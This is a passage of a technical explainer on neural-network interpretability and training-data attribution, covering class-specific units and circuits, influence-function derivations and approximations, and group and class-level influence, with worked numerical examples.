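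If those test sets were equally small, the perfect precision in the recall table may not hold when there are many more images of other classes. A detector that wrongly accepts one in a thousand such images would probably raise no false alarms among 77 of them. Among the 49,950 in ImageNet's validation set, it would raise about 50. That set has only 50 images of the class itself, so at most about half of the images the detector accepted would be correct.

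Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, used class experts to shift this balance. They studied two-class classifiers that predict one class too often. When training data are scarce, they argue, the usual training method gives too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. If more of these features point towards one class than the other, the classifier predicts that class too often. They keep only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence, choosing α and β to minimise this bias without losing accuracy on the training data.

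A VGG16 network trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, predicted whether people had labelled a face attractive. The original network gave one answer 7.7 percentage points too often. The expert reduced this to 0.2 points, so at least 7.5% of the answers must have changed. Accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 79.9%, so almost as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which is a typical effect of moving a decision threshold.

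By contrast, in a network that told birds from frogs, the tilt fell from 1.8 to 0.4 points while accuracy rose from 93% to 94%, so most of the changed answers were corrections. In a much simpler classifier for prostate data, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%. Removing weak features can help, although a better threshold might account for part of these gains.

### Telling two classes apart

A class expert separates one class from all the others. People more often want to know why the network chose one class over another particular class. Leino and colleagues address this question with the difference between the network's outputs for the two classes, which they call a comparative quantity.

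Ranking units by the difference between their influences on two classes can change which unit comes first. Suppose a feature map that responds to wheels has an influence of .30 on "sports car" and .28 on "convertible", while one that responds to a hard roof has influences of .20 and −.15. The wheel map ranks first by influence on "sports car", but the roof map ranks first by the difference, with .35 compared to .02.

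Leino and colleagues found much the same in VGG16. They measured influence at an intermediate layer, then calculated how much each pixel affected the most influential feature maps. For one photograph of a sports car, the two maps with the most influence on the "sports car" score covered a wheel and the side of the car. When they measured influence on the difference between the "sports car" and "convertible" scores, the most influential map covered the hard top instead.

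This is a plausible account of how the network separates the two classes, but it is based on a handful of pictures. The part of the image that feeds a feature map can contain windows, reflections and background along with the roof. A direct test would be to switch the map off and see whether the network confuses these two classes more often but still distinguishes other cars as accurately as before. Another test would be to edit the roof out of the photographs.

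### Disappearing experts

Some features are too small to check by eye. Leino and colleagues had this problem with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina, from class 1 (no disease) to class 5 (most severe). The only sign of class 2 is microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that cover very few pixels. Leino and colleagues therefore removed the feature from the data, retrained the network and looked for the expert in the new network.

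Leino and colleagues first trained a network on the original photographs. It recognised only about 15% of the class 2 cases, but they could build an expert from its units that recognised more. They then blurred all the photographs slightly, enough to hide the microaneurysms, and trained a second network on them. This network never predicted class 2 and put 95% of the true class 2 cases in class 1. They could not find any expert for class 2 in it, even when they accepted lower precision. They concluded that the units in the first network's expert had represented microaneurysms.

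This result is some evidence against the idea that experts only shift the balance between classes. If favouring class 2 were enough, some mask should have made the second network predict class 2 at least occasionally, with many false alarms, but none did. However, the network may have given class 2 so little weight that no mask at this one layer could make it the top prediction. Of the 53,581 photographs in the dataset, 39,539 belonged to class 1, so a network that can't detect the signs of mild disease does best by predicting class 1.

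It is less clear that the missing feature was the microaneurysms. A blur also weakens the edges of thin blood vessels, small bleeds, the fine texture of the retina, camera noise and traces of image compression. If the first network had used any of these to recognise class 2, its expert would have disappeared in the same way. The second network also came from a new training run, and the first recognised only 15% of the cases, so retraining alone could have removed that weak ability. A more specific test would erase only the microaneurysms and compare the result with erasing equally small patches of healthy retina.

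*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control of this kind, though without retraining. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of the units as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. They blurred only the patch of the photograph that a feature pointed to, and compared this with blurring a random patch of the same photograph. The score of the correct aircraft class fell by 0.478 for the chosen patch and by 0.080 for the random one. When they also blurred the eight surrounding patches, the score fell by 4.503 and 1.074 respectively. The location matters, but a random patch may often show sky, so part of the difference may come from blurring any part of the aircraft rather than the chosen part in particular.

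### Later work on class-specific units

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing controls. It identifies the connections, rather than the units, that a network needs for a class. For each photograph, an image generator makes a copy with the object replaced by plausible background. The method then gives each connection in turn the value it has for the copy, and discards the connection if the class score hardly changes. The remaining connections form the circuit for that class. This avoids setting anything to zero, and because the photograph and its copy share a background, the circuit should reflect the object more than its surroundings.

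In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept almost all of the accuracy on their class. Random sets of connections did far worse, and sets chosen by attribution patching, which relies on derivatives, were barely better than random. A version that averages derivatives along a path, as integrated gradients does, worked better but needed about ten times as many connections. The network may therefore need only a small share of its connections to recognize a class, and ranking them by derivatives at single points may be a poor way to find that share, at least for connections in this type of network.

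There is also more than one such set. Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, with a different sample of 128 photographs each time. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60% to 80% of the connections that appeared in either of them. Using more photographs made the results more stable, but the researchers think much of the variation is real, because a network can have several overlapping ways to recognise the same thing.

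Circuits for related classes also overlap. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. When Żukowska and colleagues searched for a circuit that tells two classes apart, most of its connections came from the circuits of both classes. Circuits are therefore class-specific only to a degree, even when the network's task is to separate one class from another.

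One of their experiments shows how much a random control can change the interpretation of a result. They used a model that matches photographs with captions. 11.7% of the time, it picked captions into which someone had inserted words about weapons, even for harmless photographs. Suppressing signals along the circuit for rifles, revolvers or assault rifles reduced this to about 5%. Suppressing signals along the same number of random connections reduced it to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement was not specific to the weapon circuits.

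*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Switching it off lowers accuracy mostly on the various cat classes, which is good evidence that the network uses it to recognise cats. But because the network uses the neuron for many cat classes, its activation alone can't distinguish a tabby from a lynx.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) present the closest successor to the class expert. They also keep the highest-scoring units for a class and set the rest to zero, but they add a test of stability. They draw 1,000 random subsets from 50 photographs of the class, leaving out each photograph with a probability of 60%, and rank the units again for each subset. A unit stays only if it is reliably selected more than 95% of the time. This guarantees, with high confidence, that adding, removing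 or replacing any one photograph would not change the decision about that unit.

On ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, the full network correctly classified 78% of the photographs in the tested classes. Ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the units, and the stable ones reached 95% with 34%. Selecting by activation worked less well, as it had for Leino and colleagues' experts. Circuits that Anani and colleagues chose by activation reached only 82% even after the stability test, compared with 95% for those chosen by a gradient-based score. Accuracy was highest at a middle size and fell as the circuits grew.

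Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to removing misleading units. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, many of the units that failed the stability test responded to hands and wrists. This may well explain part of the gain, but their measure can't rule out that removing units shifted the network's balance toward predicting the class. It counts correct answers only on photographs of the class, so a network that called every image a digital watch would score 100%. They also measured the 95% on the same 50 photographs they used to find each circuit.

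Their tests on unusual images raise the same doubt. On photographs that other researchers had selected because they fool classifiers, accuracy rose from 7% for the full network to 94% for the stable circuits. Another test set, ImageNet-O, consists of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, so no label is correct. The full network still gave these images the label counted as correct 81% of the time, and the stable circuits 98%. This looks more like a greater tendency to assign the label than better recognition. The gains also nearly vanished on a vision transformer, where the ordinary and stable circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

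If a unit is part of what the network has learned about a class, removing it should hurt performance on that class more than removing a random unit would. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tested this on a network that classifies sounds. Switching off 26 neurons identified as specific to both classical music and jazz changed the results for musical genres more than switching off random neurons did. Here again, the supposedly class-specific neurons were shared by two related classes.

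A set of units, or circuit, may be enough to recognise a class without being necessary for it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) tests both properties in networks that several computers trained together, each using a different mix of classes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, removing a class's circuit reduced accuracy on that class to almost zero in nearly every case. Birds were the exception in both types of network tested, because other pathways took over when the main circuit was removed. Studying only the bird circuit would therefore miss part of what these networks had learned about birds.

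## How the influence of a training example is estimated

Studying a network's units can show what it has learned about birds, but not which training photographs it learned this from. The classical influence function estimates a photograph's influence without retraining the network. It approximates how the trained network's parameters would shift if that photograph's weight in the training loss changed very slightly. Researchers then extrapolate from this small change to estimate the effect of removing the photograph entirely.

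### From a small change in weight to a score

Let θ be the list of all parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on example z. Training minimises R(θ), the average loss over n training examples. At the minimum, θ̂, the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further.

Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient of the new total must be zero:

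∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If Δ is small, each gradient at the new point is roughly the gradient at the old point plus its rate of change times Δ. For R, that rate of change is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. This gives

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ ≈ 0

The first term is zero. The last one multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so we can drop it. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

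Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, which undoes multiplication by H. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. By the chain rule, the loss on a test input then changes by that loss's own gradient times the movement of the parameters:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The product after 1/n is the influence score, which is positive for helpful examples.

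Koh and Liang show what the parts of the score do by writing it out for logistic regression, a simple two-class model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the model turns a weighted sum of the input's features x into a probability. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label of the training example, and let x′, y′ and q′ be the same quantities for the test input. The score is then

y′y × q′ × q × x′ᵀH⁻¹x

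The product y′y is +1 if the two labels agree and −1 if they differ. The factor q′ is the same for every training example, so it affects the size of the scores for a test input but not their order. The factor q gives more influence to examples that the model fits badly. If the model gives a photograph's label a probability of 0.99, its q is 0.01. A mislabelled photograph whose label gets a probability of 0.01 has a q of 0.99 and therefore 99 times the influence, other things being equal.

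The last factor compares the two inputs, but H⁻¹ can make the result very different from ordinary similarity. Suppose the test input is x′ = (1, 0) and the training input is x = (1, 2). Their plain product is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, so they look somewhat alike. If H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), then H⁻¹x = (−1, 3) and the product becomes −1. If the two inputs have the same label, the training example is now harmful. It raises the weight on the second feature, and because the two features often occur together in the rest of the data, the weight on the first must fall to compensate. This lowers the test input's score, since it has only the first feature. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 in Koh and Liang's digit experiment would look helpful to another 7, because pixel values are never negative.

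### A complete example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ. If the loss on a value x is ½(x − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, which is −6 for the 10. Every second derivative is 1, so H is 1. Removing the 10 should therefore change θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5.

For a test value of 2, the loss is ½ × 2² = 2 and its gradient is 4 − 2 = 2. The influence score of the 10 is 2 × (−6) = −12, and dividing by 4 gives a predicted change in the loss of −3. Retraining without the 10 gives a mean of 2 and a loss of 0, so the real change is −2. The prediction is not even possible, since it would make the loss −1. The same calculation for the other values gives these results:

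| Value removed | Predicted change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The formula ranks the examples correctly from most helpful to most harmful, but it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. It scores the 10 as twice as important as the 1, although removing the 1 has the larger effect. The 1 helps more than the 2, even though the test value is 2, because it offsets more of the 10's effect. When training has reached a minimum, the gradients of the training examples cancel out, so the predicted changes add up to zero. Unless every score is zero, some examples will therefore count as harmful even in a dataset with no mistakes.

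One of the two sources of error in the loss is the estimated movement of θ. Removing the 10 moves θ by −2, but the formula gives −1.5 because its Hessian still includes the 10, so the gradient of −6 is divided among four values instead of the remaining three. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing the estimated movement by 1 − h, where h is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that the example supplies. Here h is ¼, and −1.5 divided by ¾ is −2.

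The other source of error is the curvature of the test loss. At θ = 4 the loss changes at a rate of 2, but the rate falls to zero as θ approaches 2, so a straight line exaggerates the improvement. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only the movement of θ makes the prediction worse, changing it to 2 × (−2) = −4. Calculating the test loss at the corrected θ, instead of extending the straight line, gives the right answer.

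Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. With 1,000 copies of each number, the predicted change in test loss from removing a single 10 is off by only about 0.01%. But the errors can stay large even with a large dataset if the model has about as many parameters as examples, because a single example may then supply much of the curvature in some direction. In Rubinstein and Hopkins's tests of logistic regression on images, text and sound, the ordinary formula usually underestimated the effect of removing 0.1% to 5% of the data, while the rescaled version was close to the actual effect.

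Adding up individual influences is also less reliable for estimating the effect of removing a group. If we remove the 1 and the 10 together, the mean falls by 1.5. Their ordinary influences add up to a fall of 0.75 and their rescaled influences to a fall of 1, because each influence is calculated with the other value still in the data. For larger removals, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) gets much better results by also dividing by the fraction of the data that remains.

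### Avoiding the inverse

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For the teaching network with 308,200 parameters, that is about 95 billion entries, or 380 gigabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Koh and Liang only need the product of the matrix H with a vector v, so they never write out H itself. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. A program can estimate this by computing the gradient at two nearby points and dividing the difference by the distance between them. An exact method takes about as much computation as a gradient.

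An iterative method uses these Hessian-vector products to find H⁻¹v. It starts with s = v and repeatedly replaces s with v + s − Hs. Once s stops changing, Hs must equal v, so s is H⁻¹v. If H is 0.5 and v is 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5. The loss has to be scaled first so that no curvature is too large, or the values may grow without limit. Koh and Liang save time by estimating Hs from one random training example at each step. For a model trained on 55,000 digits, they got accurate results by averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps.

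Setting v to the gradient of the test loss means the calculation needs only one solve per test input, rather than one per training example. The solve gives a list s, and the score of each training example is the product of s with that example's own gradient. For ten misclassified sheep and a million training photographs, this takes ten solves instead of a million. The training gradients still take a lot of storage or computation, and *LoRIF* (2026) treats storing or recomputing them as a separate bottleneck. Storing them for the teaching network and 50,000 images would take about 62 gigabytes.

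### Where networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Koh and Liang start from a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which meets both conditions once training has converged. A neural network's loss is not convex, and engineers often stop training before it converges.

The Hessian can lack an inverse even in a model with only two parameters, u and w, and the output u × w. Doubling u and halving w leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is lowest along a curve of parameter values instead of at a single point. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the target is 1, and training ends at u = w = 1. The fit is perfect, but the curvatures along the Hessian's two main directions are 2 and 0. The curvature is 0 in the direction that follows the curve, and inverting the Hessian would require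 dividing by that 0.

If the target is 0 and training stops early at the same point, the curvatures are 3 and −1. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of that part of the score, so a helpful example can look harmful. The derivation also dropped the gradient of the training loss, which isn't zero here.

A common remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to every curvature. Damping also limits the effect of nearly flat directions. Dividing by a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1,000, but with λ = 0.01 the factor is only about 91. However, damping makes every curvature positive only if λ is greater than the absolute value of the most negative curvature, which is 1 in this example.

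The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative curvatures. It keeps the curvature that comes from how the loss depends on the output and drops the curvature that comes from how the output depends on the parameters. For the two-parameter model, it gives curvatures of 2 and 0 whether the target is 1 or 0, so any positive λ makes it invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that using it changes the question to one, known as the proximal Bregman response, in which the parameters must stay close to their trained values.

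The part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton drops is proportional to the errors that remain on the training data, so it matters most early in training. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured this on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. They replaced the Hessian with a series of approximations that took progressively less compute, and compared each set of scores with the results of about 5,000 retraining runs per setting. In an eight-layer network, the switch to Gauss-Newton caused 72% of the loss in the scores' accuracy between the full Hessian and the last approximation after ten passes through the data, but only 5% after 1,000 passes.

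### Cheaper curvature

Even the Gauss-Newton matrix is too large to store for most networks. Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, approximates it by ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of its input activation and the gradient at its output. K-FAC treats these two factors as independent, so it can store one small matrix for the activations and another for the output gradients. For the first layer of the teaching network, this reduces 94 billion entries to about 9.4 million.

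K-FAC's assumption that activations and gradients are independent is a strong one. Suppose a weight's incoming activation is 1 for half of the images and 0 for the rest, and its output gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. Their product is always 0, so the weight has no curvature, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages, each ½, and gets ¼. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, keeps K-FAC's main directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. In this example, it would correctly give 0. It can't correct the directions, though, and Hong and colleagues found that these fit the true matrix less well in deeper networks.

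*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) argues that for large models EK-FAC has a much smaller error than the step-by-step solver. But its proof assumes that EK-FAC has exactly the right directions, so it leaves out the error that Hong and colleagues observed. With enough steps, the solver can approach the right answer, though Grosse and colleagues note that it often needs thousands. A newer method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to make the solver converge faster.

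Whether the correction from K-FAC to EK-FAC is worth the extra computation seems to depend on the task. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, using K-FAC instead of EK-FAC was usually the largest single source of error in the matrix, and it clearly reduced the accuracy of the scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between the two in small language models. On average, 56.1% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained a particular grammatical pattern with EK-FAC, and 55.9% did with K-FAC. Finding sentences of the right kind is an easier test than predicting the results of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues also used damping, which makes errors in small curvatures less important, while Hong and colleagues did not.

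### Gradient similarity and random projection

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and multiplies the test gradient by the training gradient. This takes very little compute, but it ignores how the rest of the data limits changes to the parameters. In the example with two features, it would give +1 instead of −1, making a harmful example appear helpful. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the results of this shortcut in the literature as mixed.

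Many versions also rescale the gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) lists raw gradients, gradients scaled to a length of 1, and gradients adjusted as they are in Adam, a common training method. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which looks for the training examples behind a language model's harmful answers, uses the cosine between two gradients, which ignores their lengths and so stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating the list. In logistic regression, though, the cosine also cancels the factor q, so a mislabelled photograph counts no more than one that the model fits almost perfectly. The cosine would therefore be a poor choice for finding labelling errors.

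Random projection keeps some of the curvature while saving storage. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, while roughly preserving the products between gradients. Shortening the teaching network's gradients to 1,000 numbers each would reduce their storage from 62 gigabytes to 0.2. TRAK, a method from 2023, uses the shortened gradients to calculate a curvature matrix small enough to invert. It also averages the scores over several trained networks, because the result of a single training run depends partly on chance.

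Shortening the gradients can distort the influence scores even if it preserves the products between gradients, because the scores also depend on an inverse. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) proves that without damping, the shortened list needs at least as many numbers as there are directions with nonzero curvature. With damping, the required length depends on the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions whose curvature is large compared with λ. If the curvatures are 10, 1, 0.001 and 0.001, the undamped calculation needs at least four numbers, while a λ of 0.1 gives an effective dimension of about 1.9. But heavier damping also makes the differences between curvatures matter less, so the score moves closer to plain gradient similarity.

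Another way to reduce computation is to use only some of the parameters, often just those of the last layer. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, found that gradients from some layers of an image generator were much better than others at identifying influential examples. They therefore learn a weight for each group of parameters. Because the truly influential examples aren't known, their method starts from those that an existing method ranks highest, so it could reinforce that method's mistakes.

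### Following the training run

All of these calculations can be done at the final parameters, but some methods also use parameters from earlier in training. TracIn adds up gradient products during training, each multiplied by the step size. In the example with four numbers, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and takes a step of size 0.1 on the value 10. The gradient is −10, so θ moves to 1, closer to the test value of 2. The TracIn score for this step is 0.1 × (−2) × (−10) = +2. If the same step comes when θ is 4, the score is 0.1 × 2 × (−6) = −1.2. The same example can help early in training and do harm later, which a score based only on the final parameters can't show.

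TracIn doesn't require the loss to be convex or training to have converged. In practice it uses a few saved versions of the network, so it misses much of what happens between them. It also counts only the immediate effect of each training step on the test loss, not the effect on later steps. Unrolling methods include these later effects by differentiating through the training run. SOURCE approximates this calculation. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) describes MAGIC as computing the exact influence for a single deterministic training run. Sindlinger and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because neither scales well to many test inputs.

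Even an exact derivative gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing an example. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026), which applies influence functions to data for a space mission, warns that linear estimates can become less accurate as influences grow. For the four numbers, differentiating through a fully converged training run would still predict a change of −3 when the 10 is removed. This prediction is inaccurate because removing a quarter of the data is a large change.

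## How training examples shape a whole class

An influence score describes the effect of one training example on one prediction, so describing a whole class takes many scores. Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, add them up separately for each class. They use validation examples, which are labelled examples kept out of training. For a training example z and a class k, the sum is

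Pᵏ(z) = total influence of z on all validation examples of class k

The list of these sums, one for each class, is the category-wise influence vector of z. Each validation example belongs to exactly one class, so the entries add up to the total influence of z on the validation set.

Two training photographs can have the same total influence but affect individual classes very differently. Suppose one has the vector (+5, −4, 0) for sheep, dog and car, and another has (+0.4, +0.3, +0.3). Both have a total influence of +1, but the first helps with sheep and hurts with dogs, while the second helps a little with all three classes. Opposite effects can also cancel within a single entry. If a photograph scores +0.1 on each of 50 adult sheep and −0.1 on each of 50 lambs, its entry for sheep is 0, the same as for a photograph that has no effect on sheep.

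Nahin and colleagues distinguish training examples that help every class, examples that harm every class, and examples that help some classes and harm others. They tested this on 600 artificial points in two classes, after flipping the labels of 50 points in one class and 20 in the other. In a logistic regression, the mislabelled points harmed both classes, while many of the correctly labelled points helped one class and harmed the other. They then removed the points that harmed both classes and retrained the model, and after three rounds of this no mislabelled points remained.

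Nahin and colleagues also made a dataset of 700 correctly labelled points in two classes that no straight line could separate. The points' influence vectors lay roughly along a line, so any gain for one class came with a loss for the other. The researchers take this pattern as the sign that reweighting the data can't improve both classes. Finding examples that help one class and hurt the other isn't enough to show this, because two examples with vectors (3, −1) and (−1, 3) add up to (2, 2), which helps both classes.

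Their check for this pattern on CIFAR-10 is less convincing. They concluded that the vectors did not lie on a common plane because the direction in which the vectors varied most accounted for over 20% of the variation. But whether the vectors lie on a common plane depends on the direction in which they vary least.

Nahin and colleagues ran their main test on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and two text datasets, Emotion and AG News. They calculated the vectors with EK-FAC, removed the 10% of training examples that most helped or most harmed one class at a time, and retrained. Accuracy on the chosen class fell without the helpful examples and rose without the harmful ones. Accuracy on the other classes sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but the summed influence still predicted the changes, with a rank correlation above 0.8.

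Some of this success may come from changing the class balance. The most helpful examples for a class will often carry its label, and each class makes up only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so removing them may take away a large share of the class. Removing random examples with the same mix of labels would show how much the choice of individual examples matters.

Nahin and colleagues also use the vectors to reweight the training examples for the next pass through the data, aiming to improve chosen classes with little loss on the others. On a subset of ImageNet, all four chosen classes ended 1.4 to 7.7 percentage points higher than after an ordinary pass, but another class ended 13.3 points lower. On CIFAR-10, reweighting the last pass improved two of the four chosen classes and worsened the other two, compared with ordinary training.

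### When the scores of a group don't add up

Summed influences are less reliable for groups, as the example with the 1 and the 10 showed, and near-duplicates can make the error much larger. Suppose a feature appears in only four almost identical photographs, and the model has a single weight w for it. Each photograph contributes a loss of ½(1 − w)², and a penalty of ½w² keeps the weight small, so training settles on w = 0.8. Removing one photograph lowers w to 0.75, and the influence formula predicts a similar fall, 0.04. Each fall is small because the other three photographs still keep w high. The four predictions therefore add up to only 0.16, but removing all four photographs lowers w by 0.8, to 0.

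Summed influence can even rank groups in the wrong order. If another feature appears in only one photograph, its weight settles at 0.5. The formula predicts that removing the photograph will lower the weight by 0.25, but the weight actually falls by 0.5. Summed influence therefore ranks this photograph above the four duplicates together, although removing the duplicates lowers their feature's weight by more.

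Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived much the same correction as Rubinstein and Hopkins for copies of a single example, where h is the share of the curvature that the copies supply together. Here h is four fifths, so the correction multiplies 0.16 by five, which gives the right answer of 0.8.

In practice, the sums did much better than this example suggests. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets, each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. Many groups consisted of similar examples, chosen to make the sums fail. The summed influence usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, often badly, but it ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. They could not explain why, since they also constructed cases in which the predicted and actual effects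 have opposite signs. All their models were forms of logistic regression, and they left open whether neural networks would behave the same way.

One of their applications supports the concern about class balance. Automatic rules labelled a set of medical texts, and each rule could give only one of the two labels. Rules that labelled more texts had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Removing a rule that labelled many texts changed the class balance, which improved performance on one class and worsened it on the other.

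Later experiments on neural networks are less reassuring. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared summed scores with the results of retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, again using groups of similar examples. The rank correlation was high for handwritten digits but close to zero in the hardest cases. Adding a term for each pair of examples raised the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67.

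This term is positive if two examples change the model in ways that affect the test loss similarly, and negative if their effects oppose each other. Similar examples with the same label overlap, so a second one adds little, while similar examples with different labels complement each other because together they mark the boundary between their classes. The term corrects for the curvature of the test loss, but it would not correct the error in the example of the four photographs, which is in the predicted change of w itself.

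Overlap also makes influence scores misleading when researchers use them to choose training data. In the same example, the first copy raises w from 0 to 0.5, but the fourth raises it only from 0.75 to 0.8, so summed scores exaggerate the benefit of adding copies, just as they understate the effect of removing them. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) warns that taking the highest-scoring examples ignores their interactions. When Heo and colleagues selected small training sets this way, a few classes dominated the sets, and networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on random selections.

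For random groups, summing the members' scores seems to work much better. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that these sums ranked random groups accurately on three models, though they measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response rather than retraining. The error tended to be larger for groups whose members' scores varied more.

Choi and colleagues also split each of 100 random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters and calculated a category-wise vector for each cluster. In one group, the two clusters had opposite effects on several classes. Across all 100 groups, the two vectors were typically almost unrelated, with a median cosine of −0.03. A group total near zero can therefore mean that the group has little effect or that the effects of its parts cancel out.

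### Influence from class to class

We can also group training examples by label and average their influence. This gives a matrix with one row for each test class and one column for each training class. Each entry is the average influence of a training example from the column's class on a test example from the row's class.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dys-XAI*, calculated such a matrix for a classifier of dysarthria, a disorder that impairs control of speech. The classifier sorts recordings into typical speech and mild, moderate or severe dysarthria. It has a single layer, and the influence scores add up products of gradients over the course of training, much as TracIn does. These are six of the matrix's sixteen entries:

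| Test recordings | Training recordings | Average influence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 1,831 |
| Typical | Mild | −4,261 |
| Mild | Mild | 22,915 |
| Moderate | Mild | 5,400 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 21,570 |
| Moderate | Severe | 2,031 |

Averaged over the whole matrix, influence falls with distance on the severity scale, from 13,427 for the same level to 1,028 for levels one step apart, −642 for two steps and −2,561 for three. Wu and colleagues conclude that the classifier treats severity as an ordered scale. The typical end of the scale is an exception, because mild recordings oppose typical ones more strongly than moderate or severe recordings do, even though mild is the level next to typical. The matrix shows a split between typical and dysarthric speech, with neighbouring levels supporting each other only on the dysarthric side.

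Part of the pattern could arise without any learning. An untrained classifier might give each of the four levels a probability of 0.25. The gradient of the loss is then −0.75 for the score of the correct level and +0.25 for each of the others. The product of these gradients is 0.75 for two recordings with the same label and −0.25 for two with different labels. The influence score multiplies this product by the similarity of the two inputs, so it is positive for similar recordings that share a label and negative for similar recordings that don't. High influence scores between recordings of the same level are therefore weak evidence about what the classifier has learned.

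The support between mild and moderate recordings is more informative, though it has two possible explanations. Wu and colleagues think the classifier recognises acoustic features common to dysarthric speech. It may also mistake both levels for typical speech. If it gives a mild and a moderate recording a probability of 0.7 for typical speech and 0.1 for each other level, the product of their gradients is +0.32, because training on either one lowers the score for typical speech. This could well be happening, since the classifier recognised only 5.5% of the mild recordings. Poor recognition also produces large gradients, which may explain the mild class's high entry for its own level.

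Wu and colleagues tested the scores by removing training recordings. Removing the 20% that most helped the moderate class reduced accuracy on that class from 36.8% to 0.3%, while random removal changed accuracy by less than two points. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores for the mild class raised its accuracy from 5.5% to 17.6%. They attribute such gains to removing noisy or mislabelled recordings, but changing the class balance could have the same effect. They also used the same test recordings to rank the training recordings and to measure accuracy, so the improvement may be smaller for new speakers.

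The training recordings with the highest individual influence scores were almost the same for many severe test cases, and several of them were silent. The silent recordings seem to come from severely affected speakers, so the classifier may have learned to associate silence with severe dysarthria.

### The loss kernel

A class-to-class matrix depends on labels that people chose in advance. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) introduces a measure of how closely a network connects any two inputs. The method makes many small changes to the trained parameters that keep the training loss low, and records the loss on each input after each change. The kernel is the covariance of two inputs' losses across these changes, so it is positive if the losses tend to rise and fall together.

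Suppose three versions of the parameters give losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a sheep and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on a lamb. The losses on the sheep and the lamb have a positive covariance, which suggests that the network relies on some of the same parameters for both. If the losses on a car are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, their covariance with the losses on the sheep is zero.

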